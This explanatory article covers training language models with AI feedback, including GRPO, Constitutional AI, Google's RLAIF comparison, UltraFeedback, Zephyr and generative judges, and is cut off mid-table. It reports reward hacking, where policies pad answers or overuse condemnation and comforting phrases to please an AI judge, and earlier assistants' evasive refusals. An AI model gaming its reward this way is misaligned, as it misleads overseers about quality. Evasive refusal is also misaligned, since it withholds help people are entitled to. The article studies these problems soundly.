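# AI judges as a source of reward: from harmlessness training to capability training

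## How a language model is trained on another model's judgement

AI feedback is any judgement by a language model that developers use to train a language model. The judgement may be a choice between two answers, a score out of ten, or a completed checklist. When AI feedback supplies some or all of the reward in reinforcement learning, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022 for making its models less harmful. Since late 2024, researchers have used AI feedback much more widely, to train models on scientific reasoning, factual accuracy and other skills that have no simple test for a right answer.

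### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a 1961 convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

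The difference comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. But it is hard to collect enough of these answers, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. Judging answers is often easier than writing them. For example, a person who can't write a decent sonnet can still say which of two sonnets is better. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this because it needs only a score for each answer, without an example to copy.

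The model in training is the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and therefore a probability to every possible answer. The reward is a number attached to a finished answer. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Draw a prompt from the training set.
2. Sample several answers from the policy. They differ, because the policy picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities.
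3. Score each answer.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable and the tokens in low-scoring answers less so.

The next prompt goes to the slightly altered policy, and so on for thousands of rounds.

In most versions of the loop, the reward is a single number for the whole answer. If a long reply about medication scores badly because of one dangerous sentence, the number doesn't show which sentence was at fault. The policy learns which habits raise its score only by trial, over many answers. It also has to produce something good occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Murphy reviews the dispute over how DeepSeek's R1 models came to reason at length, and concludes that reinforcement learning can amplify reasoning habits that a base model already has. Murphy also cites an experiment in which a model without those habits failed to acquire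 them.

### What counts as a high score

A score of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard prompt and dismal on an easy one, so the last step of the loop needs a standard of comparison. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a mathematical model, dispensed with that network and compared each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The resulting algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is the one that most matters for what follows. It samples a group of answers, collects their rewards r, and gives answer i an advantage:

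A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / standard deviation(r)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update.

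Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem (Murphy gives eight as a common group size; *DeepSeekMath* used 64). A program awards 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to let a rare success on a hard problem still move the policy a good deal. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

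If a language model replaces the program in this formula, marking every answer two points too low does no harm, because the average also drops by two points. Using a narrow range of scores doesn't matter either. Scores of 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70 produce exactly the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because the division gives both sets the same spread. But if the small differences are random noise, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences. The judge therefore needs to rank and space answers to the same prompt correctly, while its general severity hardly matters. A consistent preference for an irrelevant feature, such as length, is a much more serious fault.

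### Four sources of reward

The loop is indifferent to where the scores come from. Developers have used four main sources, and the oldest of them for general-purpose assistants is human comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, had people compare outputs from its models and used their preferences as the reward signal. People cannot sit inside the loop and mark every answer as it appears, so the developers distilled the comparisons into a preference model, a network that gives any single answer a score. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

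P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's preference model was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts.

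Some tasks can be rewarded with a fixed check, which doesn't require a model of anyone's preferences. The check might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. These rewards are called verifiable, and *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Tülu 3 models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on them. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits them with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. His explanation is that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a neural network's output, so developers can train for longer and on more data before training goes wrong.

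The third source is an AI judge. A developer gives a language model the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions on what to look for. The judge can replace the human raters by choosing between pairs of answers, and the developer then fits a preference model to its choices. Alternatively, the judge can score each answer directly during reinforcement learning. Murphy counts both methods as RLAIF. Some judges write a critique before giving their score.

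Finally, a developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, usually written for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and a third requires a sense of intrigue that suits the theme. The judge assesses the answer against the criteria, and a weighting scheme combines the verdicts into one reward. Wolfe notes that a verifiable reward is a rubric reduced to a single criterion, with a weight of one, that a program can check.

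These sources of reward are easy to combine. *DeepSeekMath* trained its policy on scores from a reward model that had learned from a fixed check of correctness. Lambert writes that the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference models for general requests.

### Where fixed checks and human labels run out

The main reason to accept an AI judge's drawbacks is that a program cannot check everything. An essay, for example, has no final answer to match. A parent who asks whether a child's fever can wait until morning needs a reply that is accurate, addresses what the parent left out, and says plainly which symptoms would change the advice. Many different replies would do that well. A program can count the sources in a research report, but it cannot tell whether the report has weighed them sensibly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*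 (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this the verification gap, and Wolfe observes that models have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers and less evenly elsewhere. Even when a task has a checkable answer, a program that checks only that answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

Human judgement covers all of these cases, but it is expensive. As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for AI feedback from a leading model. The difference matters in reinforcement learning because so many answers need marking. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, or about 9.2 million answers in one pass. Marking them would cost over nine million dollars with humans at a dollar per answer, and about 92,000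 dollars with an AI judge at a cent per answer. Distilling human comparisons into a preference model avoids most of that cost, but the comparisons still take time to gather and they go out of date. When developers change their minds about what makes a good answer, they must adjust the old labels or collect new ones, whereas an AI judge needs only new instructions. Wolfe adds that a preference label records which answer won but not why, so developers have little control over what the preference model learns from it.

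Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback, which is cheaper, has little noise but a lot of bias. The bias matters more in training, because random errors tend to cancel over many updates while a consistent bias pushes the policy the same way every time. Lambert also reports that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage, and he doesn't expect it ever to disappear entirely.

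### When the score and the goal come apart

Every learned judge's score is a proxy for something else, such as how useful an answer is to the person who asked. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy might pad its answers because its judge scores long answers higher, even though the padding doesn't help readers.

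The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. To estimate it, the training software takes text the policy has just written, computes its log-probability under the policy and under the frozen copy of the starting model, and averages the difference. The penalty is largest where the policy often writes things the starting model would almost never have written, such as a string of rare tokens that the judge happens to score highly. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04, and a larger value would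 have kept the policy closer to the starting model.

The penalty applies to every departure from the starting model, good or bad, so a strict setting also slows the learning that developers want. It offers weak protection against faults the starting model is already prone to, such as long, confident, padded answers, because the model can produce them without any drift. Some recent work omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to use tools on mathematics problems without it, taking rewards from a rule-based check. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify with a fixed check than with a judge whose biases the model can learn to exploit.

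Nothing in this training method refers to harm. The advantage formula and the drift penalty are the same whether a score is for harmlessness or for a correct diagnosis. InstructGPT's human comparisons already rewarded answers for following instructions. But the work that gave RLAIF its name was about harmlessness, and Wolfe sees the written safety principles behind it as an early form of the rubrics now used to reward scientific and medical answers. AI feedback could be called a safety technique because of what people used it for, how it works, what its criteria contain, or what it does to the finished model, and it may qualify in some of these senses but not others. It became known as a way to train harmlessness and is now used to train ability, which raises the question of whether it was ever a safety technique in any sense that could be lost.

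## AI preference labels, for harmlessness first and for helpfulness soon after

Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic had trained an assistant on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the assistant was evasive. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could give canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to training data in which their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain its objections, without using any human labels for harm.

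People still decided what counted as harm, but they did it by writing instructions. The researchers wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages, called the collection a constitution, and added a few worked examples to show the model the format. They admit choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained, with human feedback, purely to be helpful, and which would help with more or less anything, including crimes.

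### Critique and revision

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful assistant recommends a fictitious app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. Next, the researchers tell it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new version advises the user against the hacking. Finally, they remove the critique and attach the new answer directly to the original question.

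The result has the same form as the original exchange, so the procedure can run again on its own output. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and a model had generated another 140,335 in the same style. Four rounds on these 182,831 prompts produced over 730,000 revised answers. They fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on revisions from all four rounds. To keep the new model useful, they also included the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

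The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made small improvements. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and they seem to have contributed little in the largest models, which did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critiques and simply asked for a rewrite. The researchers kept the critiques partly because written reasoning makes the process easier to inspect. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, but it made the revised answers more varied. Scores for pure helpfulness fell as the revisions went on.

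This stage gets the model to produce harmless answers, without using a reward, so that reinforcement learning can later strengthen them. If the model always explained how to hack the wifi, the judge would have no better answer to choose.

### A multiple-choice question in place of a crowdworker

The second stage copies the usual recipe for human feedback and changes the source of the harmlessness labels:

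1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. A judge, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The prompt breaks off after the words "The answer is:".
3. The researchers read off how probable the judge finds each of the two continuations.
4. They turn these probabilities into a label for the pair.

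One of the 16 principles has the judge decide which response is less harmful and choose the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers drew a principle at random for each pair of responses. They found that this gave a more robust preference model than using the same principle throughout. The judge was usually a pre-trained language model that had not been trained as an assistant.

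If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the log-probabilities of the two continuations, the label for answer A is

p_A = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B))

If the judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.45 and "(B)" 0.15, with the rest going to other text, then p_A is 0.75. This is a soft label because it records the strength of the judge's preference as well as its direction. A hard label would round it up to 1.

The difference matters when the preference model learns from these labels. Under the preference formula that InstructGPT's developers also used, the scores match a label of p exactly when

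r_A − r_B = log(p_A / (1 − p_A))

A label of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the two scores, and a label of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. No finite gap corresponds to a label of 1, so training on a hard label keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% chance of being better were in fact better about 75% of the time.

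They also tried letting the judge reason before it chose. For this they used the helpful assistant, because it wrote better reasoning, and prompted it to think step by step. The judge had usually stated its choice by the end of its reasoning, so the probability of the matching letter was close to 1, even if the judge might have been less certain when asked directly. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, forcing each one into a fixed range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, but they settled on 40% and 60%, which helped more. The judge's reasoning still determined which answer won, but a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4, so no single verdict could require a large one. Without the clamp, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

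The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. AI labels made up about 57% of the data, and a single score had to reflect both kinds of judgement. Reinforcement learning then ran as it would with human feedback. The policy started as the model from the first stage and trained on the existing prompts plus nearly a million new model-written prompts, about half provocative and half ordinary.

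### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers compared the finished models by holding conversations in which two models answered every message and the worker chose between the answers. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 model snapshots taken during training. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often workers prefer one model's answers to the other's.

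The models trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless but slightly less helpful than those Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At any given level of helpfulness, they were less harmful. Letting the judge reason first made the models slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The new models were also almost never evasive.

This apparent win for AI labels over human ones rests on an uneven comparison. The workers in the final tests were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The earlier workers, whose labels trained the rival model, had simply picked the more harmless answer, which taught that model to be evasive and put it at a disadvantage in the tests. On a separate measure, in which a model predicted how harmful people would rate each conversation from 0 to 4, both models became steadily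 less harmful during training. The experiment shows that AI labels can train harmlessness, but not how much of the advantage came from AI labelling and how much from better instructions.

Training for too long produced an early case of reward hacking against an AI judge's preferences. The models learned to overuse condemnation and warmth, which are both reasonable signs of a harmless answer. Some became overly harsh towards anyone who asked a harmful question. Others added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were and that it was there to listen.

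In response, the researchers rewrote some principles to warn the judge against preachy or overreactive answers. They credited this change, the random choice of principle, and the softer labels with improving the answers, but they judged the improvement mostly by reading samples.

### Whether the method was ever limited to harm

The paper, subtitled *Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, used AI labels only for harmlessness, but it gives several reasons to doubt that the technique was built for that purpose.

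The first motive that Bai and colleagues list is "scaling supervision", which means using AI to help people supervise other AI systems more efficiently. They expected models to match or exceed human ability at more and more tasks, and wanted oversight methods that could keep up. This is a safety concern in the broad sense, since it is about keeping control of capable systems. But it applies to any behaviour that people find hard to check, such as giving an incorrect proof or a dangerous recipe. Their next motives, in order, are to reduce evasiveness, make the principles transparent, and make the objective faster to change.

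Bai and colleagues write in footnote 5 that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness. They left human labels out of the harmlessness data because they wanted to demonstrate the technique, and human labels would have made the demonstration less clear. This does not explain why they left AI labels out of the helpfulness data. Their discussion section comes closer to a reason. They expected that a model could also learn helpfulness without human feedback, starting from a pre-trained model and extensive prompting, but they left this to future work. They also suggested using the method to change a model's writing style, tone or personality.

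The researchers' test of the judges was also broader than their training. Before building anything, they checked whether language models could pick the better of two responses in 438 comparisons intended to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Of these, 221 came from earlier work on all three qualities, and models could already get well over 90% of them right. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder and focused them on subtle questions of harm. The larger models did considerably better when they reasoned before answering. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than the biggest one tested, which had 52 billion parameters, would rival a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The evidence was strongest for harm, which the harder questions focused on, but nothing in the results suggested that the models couldn't judge helpfulness.

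Even the 16 principles for labelling harm covered other qualities. Two call for the response that is most helpful, honest and harmless, another lists "helpful" alongside "polite" and "respectful", and a fourth calls for the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer. A judge following these would sometimes have chosen an answer because it was useful or pleasant, on prompts where the stated aim was to label harm.

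This suggests that harmlessness was the first application of a general method, in which a developer could swap the principle in the judge's prompt for another. But a footnote and an expectation are weak evidence that the method would work for other purposes. Better evidence required someone to test it with a different question in the judge's prompt.

### The same pipeline with a different question

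In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) pointed out that Anthropic's experiment had never compared AI feedback directly with human feedback, and they compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on human preference labels and another on AI labels for the same kind of data, using largely the same training procedure. The policies started as the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and the judge was usually the largest version.

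The labelling step closely resembles Anthropic's. The researchers give the judge instructions, a text and two candidate responses, then convert the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" into a soft label. The instructions for judging summaries list coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as criteria and do not mention harm.

Lee and colleagues also found that the judge's choice depended on which response came first. They had the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. To correct for this, they averaged the two labels. If a judge gives 90% to whichever response comes first, each response gets 90% once and 10% once, and the average is an uninformative 50%. The bias still removes some information, but it no longer favours either response.

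Human evaluators compared the trained policies with each other and with a baseline that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response separately as harmless or harmful. The trained policies tended to write longer responses, which can sway a reader, so the researchers also estimated what the results would have been at equal length.

| What human evaluators judged | As measured | Adjusted for length |
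|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
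| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

For summaries and helpful dialogue, AI labels did about as well as human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. With both kinds of feedback, more than half of the apparent gain on summaries disappears after adjusting for length. AI labels did clearly better only on harmlessness. That result calls for some caution because the evaluators of harmless dialogue did not also rate how useful the answers were, so an evasive answer would pass as harmless.

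It is a little surprising that the AI labels worked as well as they did, because they often disagreed with human preferences. With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with the human label 78% of the time on summaries, 72% on harmlessness and only 69% on helpfulness, where chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers compared the 78% with an estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of summary pairs. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, which were presumably easier.

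A preference model's accuracy also did not predict how good the trained policy would be. On summaries, the preference model trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences 79% of the time, against 74% for the one trained on AI labels, yet people liked the resulting policies equally. A simpler labelling prompt gave a preference model with 78% accuracy but a worse policy. Someone who chooses a judge by its agreement with people could therefore choose the wrong one. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test is to run the training and have people evaluate the result.

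The judge was much larger than the policy, so the policy's improvement might have come only from the larger model's better judgment. To test this, the researchers had the smallest PaLM 2 model label the summaries instead. It agreed with people only 63% of the time, but evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline in 68% of cases, or 59% after adjusting for length. The adjusted figure is the same as with the large judge.

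They then removed the preference model altogether. In this version, direct RLAIF, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the probability of every possible score:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, then s is 7.1, which the researchers rescale to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging separates two answers that would both have received a 7. Direct scoring also avoids a weakness of preference models, which learn from answers written by an early version of the policy and become less reliable as the policy changes. With the small model as judge, evaluators preferred the new summaries to the baseline 74% of the time (65% after adjustment), and to summaries from a policy trained with the small judge's preference model 60% of the time.

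On helpful dialogue, the judge in direct scoring was the same model the policy started from, and evaluators preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. The model had improved by grading its own answers for helpfulness, an idea researchers later extended in self-rewarding language models. Lee and colleagues still advised extreme caution in fields such as medicine and law, where they thought preferences from trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

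### GPT-4 as the annotator for open models

Google could compare AI labels with human ones. Many researchers working on open models had very few human labels, and AI feedback gave them a way to get preference data. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) criticized existing AI feedback for covering only narrow domains. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that varied widely in quality. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers.

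GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty meant knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty, rather than getting the facts right. The prompt described what every score meant for each quality, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for the score it chose. It saw the four answers to an instruction together so that it could apply the same standard to all of them. GPT-4 gave over a million scores in total and separately wrote a critique of every answer. Because GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that produced the answers, it sometimes scored its own.

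Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores and trained a preference model on the result. With no human labels, the model predicted human preferences correctly 67% of the time across four datasets, better than the other open preference models they tested. Adding public human data raised its accuracy to 71%. They then used this stronger version to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B, with the PPO algorithm. Its average win rate against two older OpenAI models rose from 53% to 70% on three sets of test questions.

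GPT-4 judged those contests and had also supplied the training labels, so the model may have partly learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Cui and colleagues checked this by having three students judge a sample of the answers. On the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, people gave the trained model an average win rate of 64%, close to GPT-4's 67%. The differences were larger on some sets of questions. On one set, people gave the model a win rate of 46% and GPT-4 gave it 61%, while on another the win rate from people was 11 points higher than GPT-4's.

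Reinforcement learning improved the model's ability much less than its popularity. It raised the average score on a collection of standard question-answering benchmarks from 63.3% to 64.3%, a gain that Cui and colleagues call marginal. They note that OpenAI had reported the same about human feedback, which makes answers more agreeable without improving the underlying ability much. In 2023, then, AI labels for helpfulness mostly taught models to present what they already knew in a form that readers preferred, and did not yet amount to capability training.

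Other developers could reuse UltraFeedback without paying for GPT-4's labels again. The best-known early example is *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team started with Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on conversations written by GPT-3.5. At first the model, like GPT-3.5, opened answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team removed the conversations that contained such remarks, then built preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each instruction, they took the answer with the highest average score from GPT-4 as the winner and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the loser.

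They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate preference model nor fresh answers from the policy. DPO keeps the usual preference formula but computes an answer's score from the policy itself:

r(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_start(answer) is the probability under the frozen starting model. An answer's score rises when the policy makes it more likely than it was at the start. Training adjusts the policy until the winners tend to score above the losers. Because the method works from a fixed set of pairs and involves no reinforcement learning, Zephyr uses AI feedback but is not, strictly speaking, RLAIF.

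A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors and used no human annotation. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 also judged this test, and Zephyr remained much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and code. Models have long since surpassed these scores, but at the time Zephyr's method gave small teams a cheap way to train a good chat model.

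Both projects used AI feedback within a year of Constitutional AI, but neither aimed to make its model safer. Cui and colleagues write that they did not intentionally add any safety-oriented conversations, and warn that their models could still produce toxic or unethical text if someone deliberately provoked them. Tunstall and colleagues state that they focused mainly on helpfulness and did not consider whether Zephyr gave harmful or illegal advice.

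### How long AI labels were confined to harm

In June 2022, six months before Constitutional AI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to find faults in ordinary work, in this case summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). When one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, a model pointed out that it was set in the video game Minecraft. People who could see the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, much as Anthropic's model later revised its harmful answers.

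This work was a precursor of AI feedback rather than an example of it, because the critics were trained to imitate critiques that people had written, and their judgments were not used as a reward. Saunders and colleagues shared the first motive of Constitutional AI, to help people supervise work that is hard to evaluate, but they focused on the accuracy of summaries rather than on harm.

The next prominent use of AI labels as a reward was also for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes prompting GPT-4 to classify answers using a human-written rubric. The categories included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, and an answer with forbidden content. OpenAI used these classifications to give GPT-4 extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing plainly safe ones. It reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content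 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but it had made several other changes, so the figure doesn't isolate the classifiers' effect. Like Anthropic, OpenAI still used human feedback for its general training.

Google's experiment with summaries and helpful dialogue came six months later, followed in October 2023 by UltraFeedback and Zephyr. In published work, then, AI labels were used only for harmlessness training for about nine months after Constitutional AI, chiefly at two companies that already had large collections of human preferences for everything else. The period may have been shorter, because Lee and colleagues cite a June 2023 paper on training summarisers to be factually consistent, with rewards from a model that checks whether one text follows from another. It is harder to know what the companies were doing internally. Developers kept using AI labels for safety training, but by the end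 of 2023 anyone could download a large set that GPT-4 had produced for other purposes.

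## Generative reward models, which write out their judgement before scoring

A preference model trained on UltraFeedback learns from GPT-4's ratings of the answers but not from the reasons GPT-4 gave, and it can't write reasons of its own. Developers usually make such a model, called a scalar reward model, by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs one number instead of text. It is fast because it reads the prompt and the answer only once before scoring, but it has to catch any mistake in that single reading.

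A generative reward model keeps the ability to write. It produces a critique or some reasoning, and the developer takes the score from that output. One version of the judge in Constitutional AI already reasoned before it chose an answer, but that judge was an existing assistant with a new prompt. In 2024, researchers began training judges to write better judgements.

### One winner, or a score for each answer

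A judge can work pairwise, by picking the better of two answers, or pointwise, by giving each answer its own score. Pointwise scores suit reinforcement learning better. GRPO, for example, needs a reward for every answer in a group, and comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons. A pairwise judge also has no natural way to grade a single answer.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out another advantage of written judgements. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again adds nothing. A generative judge picks its words partly at random, so a second judgement may include something the first missed. Developers can therefore get better scores by sampling several judgements and combining them.

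### Training the judge, from 2024

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to check solutions to mathematics problems. In the simplest version, the judge reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to one token:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

In the fuller version, the judge checks the solution step by step before it answers. Its reasoning can vary from one check to the next, so the researchers sampled 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes".

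In one of their examples, the problem is to work out how much Tim saves when he cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999. By writing out its reasoning, the generative judge found that the pair costs $16, and its average score for the solution was 0.0015.

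The researchers had another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write examples of good checking to train the judge. Keeping only the explanations that reached the right verdict didn't work well, because a model that guesses between yes and no is right half the time. So they showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote, which made real errors easier to find, and then discarded any explanation that still reached the wrong verdict.

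In the tests, a model wrote several solutions to each problem and submitted the one the judge scored highest. With a generative judge, this raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 73% to 93.4%. The 73% is the result without a judge, so the gain includes whatever a scalar judge would also have achieved. A fairer test compared generative and scalar judges trained only on grade-school problems. On college mathematics, the model solved 47.6% of problems unaided, 53.0% with the scalar judge and 56.1% with the generative one. On elementary mathematics, the generative judge was only half a point ahead of the scalar one. A generative judge that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning did about as well as a scalar one or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from writing out the reasoning.

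In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a pairwise judge of general preferences, built from Llama 3.1 8B, using a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The judge compares two answers many times, and the researchers then train it to imitate the reasoning that led it to the right winner.

Training only on reasoning that reached the right winner did not improve the judge, whose accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after. Mahan and colleagues also tried using the failures. They applied DPO to pairs of judgements, preferring reasoning that reached the right winner over reasoning that reached the wrong one, and accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as scalar models. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels, rather than with people.

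The written reasoning was more useful on unfamiliar material. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the DPO-trained judge scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge and 78.9% for a version trained to choose without reasoning. The difference was clearest on safety questions, where the DPO-trained judge scored 91.0% and the best scalar model scored 81.8%. UltraFeedback wasn't built to cover safety, so the judge was probably drawing on what Llama had already learned about harmful requests.

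The researchers repeated the experiment with training data on mathematics, code and logic. On problems similar to the training data, the scalar models scored about 94% and the generative judge scored 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the generative judge scored 87.2%, while the standard scalar model did worse than chance.

### DeepSeek-GRM and its self-written principles

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University set out to build a judge for prompts of any kind. They first tested whether a judge scores better when it has principles to follow. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test question and used them to score the answers. The researchers kept the principles that had led it to the known best answer and called these filtered principles. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of difficult comparisons from RewardBench.

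| Judge | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

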